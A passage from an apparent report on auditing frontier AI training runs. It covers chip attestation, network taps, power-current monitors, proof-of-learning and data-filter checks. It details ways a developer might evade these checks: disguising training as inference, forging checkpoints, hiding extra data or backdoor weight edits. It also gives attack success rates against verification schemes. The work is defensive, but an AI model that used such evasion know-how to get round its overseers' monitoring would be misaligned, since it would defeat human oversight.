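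A developer gains little by changing the number of chips and the length of the run to avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent in the cases Shavit calculated, because inspectors visit more times during a longer run. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

The snapshots may be a greater burden than the inspections. With 100,000 chips and one snapshot per chip every ten days, some chip in the run would freeze every 8.6 seconds. The chips in a training run work in step, so the rest might have to wait. If they did, and each freeze lasted one second, the run would lose about 12 per cent of its time. The auditor could make up for fewer snapshots by inspecting more chips. Suppose the developer has 300,000 chips and a secret run occupies 100,000 of them for 40 days. With a snapshot every ten days, inspecting six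 random chips afterwards would give a 90 per cent chance of finding the run. With a snapshot every hundred days, the same chance would require 20 inspections, but the lost time would fall to about 1 per cent.

Small runs are a different matter:

| Run to catch | Size (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Projected model with a trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
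| PaLM, a 2022 Google model | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 |

The last row is close to the estimated compute that Meta used to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model on demonstrations. The 170-chip-hour fine-tuning job in the earlier example would almost certainly go undetected. If each chip saved one snapshot every ten days, there is about an even chance that no chip would save one during the job. Inspecting 1,000 of the developer's 300,000 chips would have roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the job.

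### What a chip can prove about itself

Snapshots are only as good as the firmware that takes them, so the auditor has to know which firmware a chip is running. Chips already on sale can show this through hardware attestation, a statement signed by a key inside the chip about the firmware or software it was running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on Nvidia's H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software:

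1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the chip's identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware and measures the firmware, which means hashing it. It combines the secret key with these measurements to make a second key for signing reports.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
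5. The verifier traces the signature back to Nvidia through a chain of certificates, checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with the values that Nvidia publishes.

The chip includes the random number in its report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, so nobody can pass off last month's report as today's. If everything matches, the verifier knows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia chip in its protected mode, with the expected firmware and driver (the software through which a computer controls the chip).

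The report contains nothing about training, so a chip would return the same report whether it was training on hazardous biology or poetry. Nvidia produces the expected values when it builds the driver and the chip's start-up firmware. According to Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, each file of values holds a version number, the hashes and Nvidia's signature. Nvidia has never seen the developer's training code or data, so its files can't describe them.

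The host computer can supply some of what is missing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a full check pairs the chip's report with a signed measurement of the software that the host's processor loaded at launch. To test a training plan, the auditor would have to build on that:

| To establish | What the auditor needs besides the chip's report |
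|---|---|
| Which training code started | A host measurement that includes the training code, and the hash of the approved version |
| That no other code ran later | Measured software that refuses to load anything else after launch |
| Which data the run used | A logger inside the measured software that hashes every batch and signs the list |
| That this was the whole run | The same evidence for every chip, after every restart and amendment |

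The last row would take a lot of work. The example run uses 12,500 servers and restarts about 1,200 times, and every change to the code changes the hash that the auditor should expect. Somebody would also have to test the texts themselves, since the signed list would hold only their fingerprints.

Nvidia's protected mode lets a customer rent chips without trusting the company that runs the data centre. A training audit is different because the developer may control both the rented machine and the building, and can keep the chips for years. Physical access weakens any chip's security, and Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design doesn't try to resist sophisticated physical attacks. They also found weaknesses in how the chip exchanges data with the host, which they reported to Nvidia, and couldn't assess one important route because its software is closed. Shavit proposes inspecting chips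 for damage, since most physical attacks leave marks that would be very hard to hide, especially with tamper-evident packaging. A valid attestation report is therefore good evidence that an honest developer configured its chips correctly, but an auditor who suspects concealment should also inspect some of the chips.

The feature has spread from single chips to whole racks:

| Nvidia generation | What the protection covers |
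|---|---|
| Hopper, which includes the H100 | The first commercial version; the system that Gu and colleagues tested in 2025 could protect only one chip at a time |
| Blackwell | Several chips together, with encrypted links between them |
| Vera Rubin | A rack of 72 AI chips and 36 host processors |

Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin version its third generation. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting the racks. A run on 100,000 of these chips would need about 1,400 racks. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, advertised a talk on extending Nvidia's attestation to several machines. It described even one rack's parts as a challenge to attest as a single system. So an auditor can already obtain signed reports on firmware, but linking them into a history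 of one frontier run would take custom engineering.

### Receipts from a separate processor

In Petrie and colleagues' proposal, the receipts for tracing a model's history would come from a second processor that monitors the AI chip. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and this "guarantee processor", which would read all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key that signs the records and could also disable the chip permanently.

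Suppose three groups of chips in the example run contribute 5 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The processors could combine their receipts into one for 1.26 × 10²⁶, then issue another showing only that the total is below 1.3 × 10²⁶. The auditor could confirm that the run stayed under the cap without learning how the developer divided the work.

Receipts could also include hashes of the training data and show whether the developer used reinforcement learning. This is much closer to what is needed to check an approved plan than a report on firmware. But to confirm that certain data was left out, Petrie and colleagues suggest only a check that all the data came from known, audited datasets, which they call a naive solution. They also admit that a developer might smuggle in computing through files that it labels as training data. The biology answers would enter the example run this way,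 because the receipts would show 10 billion tokens of data but no information about the model that wrote them. To detect this, the processors would also have to trace the file's history.

FlexHEG is still a design, and its developers expect that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop. They suggest that an early version could use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the special enclosure. That might suit a domestic auditor who can visit the building, because the hardware wouldn't have to withstand a hostile state's tampering on its own.

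### Tapping the network

An auditor can also record what passes through the data centre's cables, without modifying the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a device that would sit on every link between the chips and the outside world. It would hash the contents of all traffic in both directions and send only these fingerprints to the auditor. It would also rewrite message headers and adjust timing, since a developer could hide messages in either. The developer would store the original traffic. The auditor would later pick fingerprints at random, and the developer would supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

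If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance if it had misreported one in a million. The auditor can do better by asking about particular events. For instance, the finished weights have to leave the building for release, so the auditor can compare what left with what the developer published, and any difference means somebody changed the model afterwards.

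A tap at the edge of the data centre is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the work itself. In the example, the second model could train in the same building and write its answers there, and the approved model could learn from them without any of that traffic crossing the tap. The auditor would see signs of this only if the biology texts came in from outside while the device was running. Taps between the chips would capture the numbers they exchange during training, but Baker and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem to confirm from such data that the chips ran only the declared job.

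The device exists only as a specification. Its designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months with fairly cheap parts. They assume that someone physically monitors the building, since the developer could otherwise bypass the tap by running another cable or carrying out a disk.

### Measuring the current

Training and inference draw power in different patterns because only training includes a backward calculation and a weight update. The update spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so the current drops briefly. A sensor around the chip's power cable can detect this drop, and the developer can't falsify the reading through software, as they could with the chip's own power meter.

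Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped such a sensor to one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a classifier to sort them into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that weren't in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent. After being trained on examples of other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which scattered small updates among ordinary inference, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised that to at least 98 per cent.

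A classifier of this kind needs examples of what it should catch. Kimpson tested the reverse approach, in which the auditor records only the work that the developer has declared and flags anything that looks different. The experiment also used one H200, running a language model with 168 million parameters, and collected 23.4 hours of current readings over 62 runs. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A program learned the current patterns of these activities, then checked new readings in five-second windows and raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows did not fit those patterns.

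The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds for those that set off a new alarm. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

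That false-alarm rate is not very reassuring, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. There were no alarms during text generation, but a test that short is statistically consistent with as many as six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours would be far too many for a large company. The example developer uses 120 million chip-hours to serve customers during the run, so it would get nearly 14 million alarms in 40 days. A real system would need much longer tests and a way to combine readings from many chips before calling an inspector.

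The recordings of declared work also have to be right. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of them, the monitor was in alarm 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so an auditor would soon notice the mistake. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because they can hide training without causing extra alarms. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training entirely. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings, spreading them over several days, and regularly running known training that resembles what a cheat might hide, to check whether the alarm goes off.

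Under good conditions, measurements of a chip's electric current can distinguish training from declared inference, but an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, hidden training, openly declared training and heavy computing unrelated to AI all got similar scores. The method also can't distinguish one training recipe from another, because training on hazardous biology takes the same arithmetic as training on harmless text. Sensors on the 100,000 chips of the declared run would therefore show only that the chips were training, which the auditor already knew.

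They would be more useful on the chips that the developer reports as idle or serving customers, where any training would be a discrepancy. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, which a domestic regulator could arrange more easily than a foreign one. But some of the work that shapes a model is inference. If the developer had its second model write the biology answers on chips assigned to customers, the current would probably look much as it does when those chips answer customers' questions. The same is true of generating rollouts, which takes most of the chip-hours in the example's reinforcement learning.

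## Re-running parts of the training

Current sensors and hash commitments can't show whether the training described in a log happened. To test the log, an auditor can load a saved checkpoint, train on the data that the log lists next, and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the auditor has to pick a few segments (the stretches between neighbouring checkpoints) and decide how closely the results must match.

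### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out the basic method. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check training that a contractor had carried out. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which data went into each batch, and a hash of that data. The auditor then:

1. checks that the starting weights look random, or come from an earlier model with its own record;
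2. measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next;
3. repeats the segments with the largest moves;
4. accepts the record if each repeated segment ends within a set distance of the saved checkpoint.

The auditor starts by re-running the parts of training where the weights changed most, because honest training mostly changes the weights a little at a time, while a forger who has to get from invented weights to the real ones will probably need a larger change.

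The set distance allows for small differences that build up even when nobody cheats. The team measured these on small image-recognition networks, as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently. For the smaller network, repeating one step gave a difference of about 0.001, but repeating the whole run gave about 0.96. The second run ended almost as far from the first as an independently trained model, despite having the same starting weights and data order. Checkpoints therefore have to be fairly close together, and in these tests one per pass through the data was enough.

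Other researchers later produced forged records that passed this scheme.

### A protocol for the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a protocol designed to stop every such forgery that had been published. They call the problem proof-of-training-data, because the developer has to show which data produced the weights as well as how much work it did. The developer hands over its training transcript, including the checkpoints, and the auditor trusts none of it at first.

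For any segment that the auditor repeats, the protocol measures a reproduction error:

**error = distance between the repeated and reported end points ÷ average distance that the weights moved in the two versions**

If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and the end points are 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02. The auditor sets a limit that the error from an honest repeat will nearly always stay under.

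The protocol also takes away the developer's choice of random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer who could choose freely might start from weights already close to the finished model, or invent data that pushes the weights in a convenient direction. Under the protocol, the seed has to come from the data itself:

**seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)**

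Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and r is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs. Changing one letter in one document produces a new seed, and so a completely different training order. To invent data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger needs to know what the weights will be when the model reaches that data, but can't know this because the order depends on the finished dataset.

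This works best for a fixed dataset. If the developer adds data in stages, as Marin did, Choi and colleagues would give each new batch its own seed, provided the batch is too large for a forger to try every order.

### The memorisation test

Repeating segments is expensive, so the auditor also needs a cheap test to run on all of them. Choi and colleagues found one in the way language models learn. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar texts it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure it like this:

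**M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d**

W is a checkpoint, d is a text the developer says it used, and loss is the prediction error. The held-out texts come from the same dataset, but the developer keeps them out of training, and the seed determines which ones. A positive M means the model predicts d better than comparable unseen texts.

The auditor calculates M at the checkpoints before and after the segment that supposedly contained d. Suppose the loss on held-out texts is 3.0 at both checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Then M rises from 0 to 0.2. A rise for one text is weak evidence, but across a large sample of texts, M should rise during the declared segment. If it rises elsewhere or not at all, the checkpoints or the data order may be false.

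The same measurements can show whether the developer skipped some of the data. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should have rises in the lowest tenth for held-out texts. If only 3 per cent of the declared texts have rises that low, the developer skipped at most about 30 per cent of the declared texts.

A full audit would go as follows:

1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the released model, then recalculate the seed, the starting weights and the data order.
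2. In every segment, run the memorisation test on a random 1 per cent of the texts.
3. In every segment, check that the loss on held-out texts changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
4. Repeat any segment that looks wrong, along with some random ones, and measure the reproduction error.

The random repeats matter because a developer could add secret data to every segment. The weights would then move too far in all of them, so no segment would stand out from its neighbours.

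### What the protocol caught

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments, then simulated several kinds of cheating:

| Forgery | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the records of two different runs | The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no memory of the text before it |
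| Inventing checkpoints partway between two real ones | The loss looked normal, but the model hadn't memorised the declared text |
| Skipping 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data | The estimate of skipped data rose |
| Adding 50 per cent more text of the same kind, or 5 per cent of computer code | The weights moved further than in other segments |

The new tests use 1.3 per cent of the training compute with 1 per cent sampling. This doesn't include repeating any of the 18 segments, which would add another 5.6 per cent per segment.

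The memorisation test didn't detect the added data, even when there was 50 per cent more of it, because the auditor can test only the texts on the developer's list. Liu and Sharma (2026) make the same criticism in *Training Witnesses*, noting that a model can memorise all the declared data in the right order and still have trained on other data. This weakness is serious when the plan excludes hazardous biology, because the test would miss any such data that the developer left off the list.

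Choi and colleagues say that the protocol can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. It also can't detect small direct edits to the weights, which could install a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger). If we divide the example's pretraining into 1,000 segments, each covers 50 billion tokens. Adding 100,000 biology documents of 1,000 tokens each to one segment would enlarge it by 0.2 per cent, far less than the additions in the experiment. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and nobody can calculate a seed from it beforehand.

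It is unclear how well the memorisation test would work on a frontier model. The effect was stronger in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million, where it faded near the end of training. That is encouraging, but the example model has 400 times as many active parameters as the billion-parameter model.

### Why identical runs give different results

Computers store most fractions approximately and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps four digits of each number. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

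A training chip splits each large sum among thousands of small calculations that run at the same time. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different types of chip divide this work differently, and that memory delays can also change the order in which it finishes. They trained the same image-recognition network on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same seed and the software set to avoid random variation. Its accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent.

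Some differences come from elsewhere in the system. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed gives different random numbers on different kinds of processor, and that ordinary data loaders change the order of the batches when the number of chips changes. Honest developers often change the number of chips mid-run, as Marin did when it ran short of spares.

An auditor can accept these differences and set a tolerance, as Jia and colleagues did, but a cheater can exploit that tolerance. The alternative is to make repeated runs match exactly. Any mismatch then indicates error, corruption or cheating, and the auditor can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints.

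### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues get an exact match by keeping a record of how the developer's chips rounded. Training uses higher precision than the model needs, and the software rounds the results after each layer, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The developer records which way it rounded values near the midpoint, and the auditor rounds the same way wherever the two chips would differ.

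The method exactly reproduced the training of a 23-million-parameter image model and the fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 across all three chip types. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the developer had to store many more because it couldn't predict which ones would matter. The GPT-2 record took up about 20 megabytes per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The team had not yet adapted the method to training spread over many chips, which every frontier run needs.

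The auditor in this scheme repeats the entire run only if someone challenges the result. If the two versions differ, a search through their hash trees finds the first checkpoint where they do, and a judge repeats only the computation leading to it. This is a form of optimistic verification, in which people accept a result by default, but it can be checked later and a false result carries a penalty.

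### Exact repeats at larger scale

Developers can also fix the order of the additions in advance by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip. The resulting slowdown has shrunk quickly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that early kernels of this kind reduced the speed of running an 8-billion-parameter model by about 61.5 per cent, and that a later version reduced it by about 34 per cent. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports a speed loss of about 20 per cent for matrix multiplication alone. With *Detent* (2026), each token takes 4 to 17 per cent longer, and the system can exactly replay reinforcement learning rollouts from models with up to 70 billion parameters.

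Those figures mostly concern running models, but developers have also made training repeatable. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its kernels give identical results across pretraining, post-training and ordinary use, with minimal overhead. DeepSeek wanted this for debugging and stability, so a frontier developer may adopt repeatable training for its own reasons before any auditor asks.

Training that repeats exactly on one type of chip may give different results on another. Donaghy and colleagues solved this harder problem for Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model. They fixed the order of every sum, made all processors follow the same rounding conventions, and calculated each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. They also kept the data order the same regardless of the number of chips. An auditor can replay any pretraining step on an ordinary computer and compare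 the result bit for bit. The team published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and hopes that many volunteers will check the whole run between them.

Requiring an exact match would expose even a tiny data addition or weight edit, if the auditor repeats the affected step. It could also cast suspicion on honest developers, because if a faulty chip silently produced a wrong number during the original run, a correct repeat would not match it. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed segment on other machines and check the hardware logs before accusing anyone.

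Liu and Sharma try to make small changes detectable without repeating every update. Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights at each update by combining them in fixed ways and hashing the results, and it occasionally repeats an update. Cheating would either alter the fingerprint or require changing so many weights that a repeated update should reveal it. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory by at most 11 per cent. The practical version assumes that the developer can't alter a disguised program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption for a frontier company with full control of its hardware.

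### OVIG

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, keep a tolerance but try to make it too narrow to be useful to a cheat. Their system is for customers who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, data and settings, and measures how much honest results vary between types of chip.
2. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and lodges hash commitments to these states.
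3. A random draw then selects some of the intervals.
4. A committee repeats those intervals and compares gradients, which are the instructions for changing each weight, at the repeated and reported end points.
5. If the differences exceed the published limits, the provider loses its payment and a deposit.

The team compares gradients because later steps in the update can shrink the signs of cheating in the weights. It also sets limits for many percentiles of the differences, including the median and the maximum, because an average could hide a big change to a few weights.

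Su and colleagues measured how much honest runs varied on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They then tested OVIG on language, image-recognition and image-generation models. It caught every case in which the provider dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, secretly used lower precision or altered the input data.

They also simulated a provider who knew the limits and tried to make a model give chosen wrong answers. Without any check, the attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Adding a constraint based on Choi and colleagues' memorisation test made no difference. Comparing weights, as in proof-of-learning, stopped the attack when the committee checked single steps, but every attack succeeded when it checked intervals of 2,000 steps. Under OVIG, no attack succeeded at either length. Ordinary tests of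 the finished model would probably have missed the tampering. In a separate trial, the attack changed all ten chosen answers but moved the model's overall accuracy by only 0.024 percentage points.

These results apply only to the intervals the committee checks. If it checks 5 per cent of all intervals, a provider who cheats in just one has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection, and OVIG relies on the deposit to make this unprofitable. The deposit could deter a contractor who skips work to save money. Setting a large enough deposit is harder for a frontier developer, whose gain from breaking an approved plan might be worth billions.

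At that 5 per cent rate, with intervals of 2,000 steps, the system added 14.3 per cent to the computation needed for a modelled fine-tuning run. That run changed only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, although the team also measured honest variation when training about a billion. These tests, like those on Open-1B and those by Liu and Sharma, used models at the scale of billions of parameters, so applying any of these methods to a frontier run would still be a large extrapolation.

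### How many segments to repeat

Suppose that 50 of the example's 1,000 pretraining segments are false. If the auditor picks one at random, the chance of missing them all is 950/1,000. The chance that a second pick also misses is 949/999, and so on. Each segment takes about 84,300 chip-hours to repeat at the original speed. Assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Segments repeated | Chance of finding at least one of 50 false segments | Chance if only one is false | Chip-hours | Cost |
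|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 2% | 1.7 million | $3.4 million |
| 60 | 96% | 6% | 5.1 million | $10 million |

Re-running sixty segments would occupy all 100,000 chips for about two days. That is only 6 per cent of the pretraining compute, but it would cost more than Brundage and colleagues expect a year of the most thorough audit to cost.

Saving checkpoints more often would give the same chance of detection for much less computing, because the number of segments to repeat depends on the share that are false, and each segment would be shorter. At the K2 Team's original spacing of about 250 steps, the example would have about 6,000 segments, and repeating 60 would take about 840,000 chip-hours. The developer would have to store roughly 29 petabytes of checkpoints, but could delete most of them once the auditor had chosen which segments to repeat.

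Random sampling works badly if the cheating affects very few segments. If someone trained on biology texts for a day and then cut that day out of the record, the only false segment might be the one where the remaining parts join. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment to catch this kind of forgery. Across the join, the model would have trained on about 29 times as much data as the record shows, so the distance test would have a good chance of flagging it. Honest changes, such as the K2 Team's decision to discard the optimiser's state, could also look odd, and the auditor would need the amendment log to explain them.

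The auditor also has to allow for false alarms. When Su and colleagues applied limits from one dataset to another, OVIG rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals. At that rate, an auditor who checked 60 honest intervals would have about an even chance of wrongly rejecting at least one, if the errors were independent.

### Limiting the resources for a forgery

Choi and colleagues' protocol has to withstand any forgery that a developer could feasibly compute. Compute accounting makes this easier. Baker and colleagues point out that the developer has limited computing left for a forgery if the auditor can rule out large undeclared jobs and confirm that none of the declared jobs was producing one.

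In the example, the accounting left 8 million chip-hours unexplained, less than a tenth of what pretraining used. If the real pretraining used as many chip-hours as the declared version, the developer would have to produce the false record within that remainder. This rules out secretly doing a second full run to generate believable checkpoints, but some forgeries might need little enough compute to fit.

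Baker and colleagues suggest further constraints. The auditor could require repeated segments to reproduce values that the chips or network taps recorded during the original run. The auditor could also supply a random number partway through training for the developer to use in later steps, which would show that those steps happened after the number was supplied. Each added constraint makes a false record harder to produce, but nobody has proved that any particular set is sufficient.

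The auditor should also inspect the training code before running it. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to calculate an update but copies in prepared weights hidden in the data files. Re-running this code would reproduce every checkpoint perfectly, so re-running alone would not expose the substitution. The auditor can look for it by calculating some of the gradients with separately written code.

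## Checking what data the model was trained on

If rerunning a segment of training reproduces the reported checkpoint, the developer's data list is probably right for that segment. The auditor still has to check whether the listed data complied with the plan and whether the list covers the whole run. For this, the auditor needs data lineage, a chain of records that traces each text from its source to the batch in which a chip processed it.

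### From source to chip

Data usually passes through seven steps, though the order varies:

| Step | Record that would show the team followed the plan | How the list and the loaded data can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, date, licence and fingerprint of each file | Someone adds a file by hand |
| Filtering | The filter's code, version and threshold, with counts of documents in and out | An unfiltered copy stays on the cluster |
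| Deduplication | Which copy of a text the software kept | The surviving copy carries another source's name |
| Mixing | Each source's share, and how often it repeats | An engineer changes the shares mid-run |
| Tokenising | The tokeniser's version and a token count for each file | Software cuts long documents short or drops unreadable files |
| Shuffling | The random seed and the resulting order | A restart uses a different seed |
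| Loading | A fingerprint of every batch, with its training step | The loader reads the wrong folder, or repeats batches after a crash |

Document and token counts should agree from one stage to the next, or the records should explain the gap. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, the strongest filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. To keep the number of training tokens the same, the team trained the filtered models on their data slightly more than once. An auditor who saw only the filtering record would expect fewer training tokens.

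*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging any waiver for a particular data source alongside the approval to start training. Without that entry, a source that a manager had approved could look like one that somebody had added without permission.

The loading record is the most useful record because it is made closest to the point where data reaches the chips. Leaked test questions remained in Marin's training data after the filter was corrected because the cluster still held the old data. An auditor should therefore sample the batches that were loaded, not the folder of approved files.

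### Confirming that data was included

Under the example plan, every item in a named set of safety demonstrations must appear in the fine-tuning batches. The auditor can pick 300 items at random from the set and look for their fingerprints in the loaded batches. If all 300 are there, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the set is missing. Looking up fingerprints takes little computation, so the auditor may as well check the whole set. This works even if the log is incomplete, because an item found in one batch was included regardless of what the missing batches contain.

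A plan might also say what share of the data the demonstrations should make up. If the promised share is 5 per cent, a random sample of 10,000 loaded examples would measure the actual share to within about 0.4 percentage points.

But a model doesn't necessarily learn from all the data loaded during training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses loss masking to keep a model from learning medicine. The model still reads the masked tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. A developer could mask every safety demonstration this way and still pass the fingerprint test, so the batch record has to show which tokens were masked.

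### How well filters work

To check that data was excluded, the auditor has to re-test the developer's filter, and recent studies give some idea of how accurate such filters are. *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter for text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with two or more of these terms go to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove them. The strongest version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags.

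Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Anthropic. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. The table gives recall (the share of target text that a filter catches), precision (the share of flagged text that really is a target) or F1, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect filter:

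| Filter | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* blocklist | Scientific papers, rewritten papers and labelled web pages | Recall 98%, precision 44% |
| Anthropic, small fine-tuned model | Answers written by a language model | F1 0.94 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions | The same answers | F1 0.96 |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | Educational web pages | F1 0.94 |
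| Rathi and Radford, single tokens | Educational web pages | F1 0.89 |

These scores may not hold for real training data. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they used a model to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on these synthetic documents but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When the team used it as a second check on documents that the smaller model had flagged, the trained model's score on dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

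The *Deep Ignorance* figures raise the same problem. The blocklist's precision of 44 per cent on that test set implies that it wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the harmless documents, yet it flagged only 8.42 per cent of all documents in the real pretraining data. The test set was unusually hard, partly because it included web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. An auditor therefore has to measure error rates on documents from the run itself.

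Imperfect filters can still be useful. The strongest *Deep Ignorance* filter cut a 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of biothreat-related knowledge from 52.8 to 39.9 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Anthropic's chosen filter cut accuracy on a similar test from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But Rathi and Radford found that when a filter is fairly accurate, even a small increase in its error rate makes it much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text.

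Their token filter also complicates the audit because it leaves documents in the dataset and masks or replaces only the medical passages. A search of the original documents would therefore find forbidden text even if the developer was honest. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that trains on forbidden text with an opposing signal to suppress the model's knowledge. Both methods might serve the purpose of the exclusion in the example, but they could violate its wording, which bars hazardous documents from every batch. Before approval, the reviewer should decide whether the exclusion allows these methods.

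### Testing the biology exclusion

Before searching for hazardous biology, the auditor has to show that the list of loaded data is complete. If the log listed only 49.9 trillion of the example's 50 trillion tokens, 100 billion would go unexamined, ten times the number in the second model's biology answers. The memorisation test wouldn't reveal the missing data, because it also covers only listed texts.

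The auditor can then run the agreed filter on everything in the log. It should flag nothing, because the developer promised to remove every document that fails it. This test shows only whether the developer applied the filter. To measure how much the filter missed, the auditor needs a separately built classifier. *DETER* warns that when the same classifier selects the training data and the test data, both may share its blind spots.

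Suppose that the average document has 1,000 tokens, so that the run loaded 50 billion documents, counting repeats. The test could go as follows:

1. Once the developer can no longer change the log, the auditor picks 1 million loaded documents at random.
2. The independent classifier flags 1,050 of them. Earlier tests suggest that it catches 90 per cent of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.
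3. The auditor corrects for those errors:

**true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)**

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.00105 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 56 hazardous documents per million, which would mean 2.8 million across the run. But if the false-positive rate were really 0.105 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the estimate would be zero. When hazardous documents are this rare, the correction is too sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate to be much use by itself, so biologists should read the 1,050 flagged documents.

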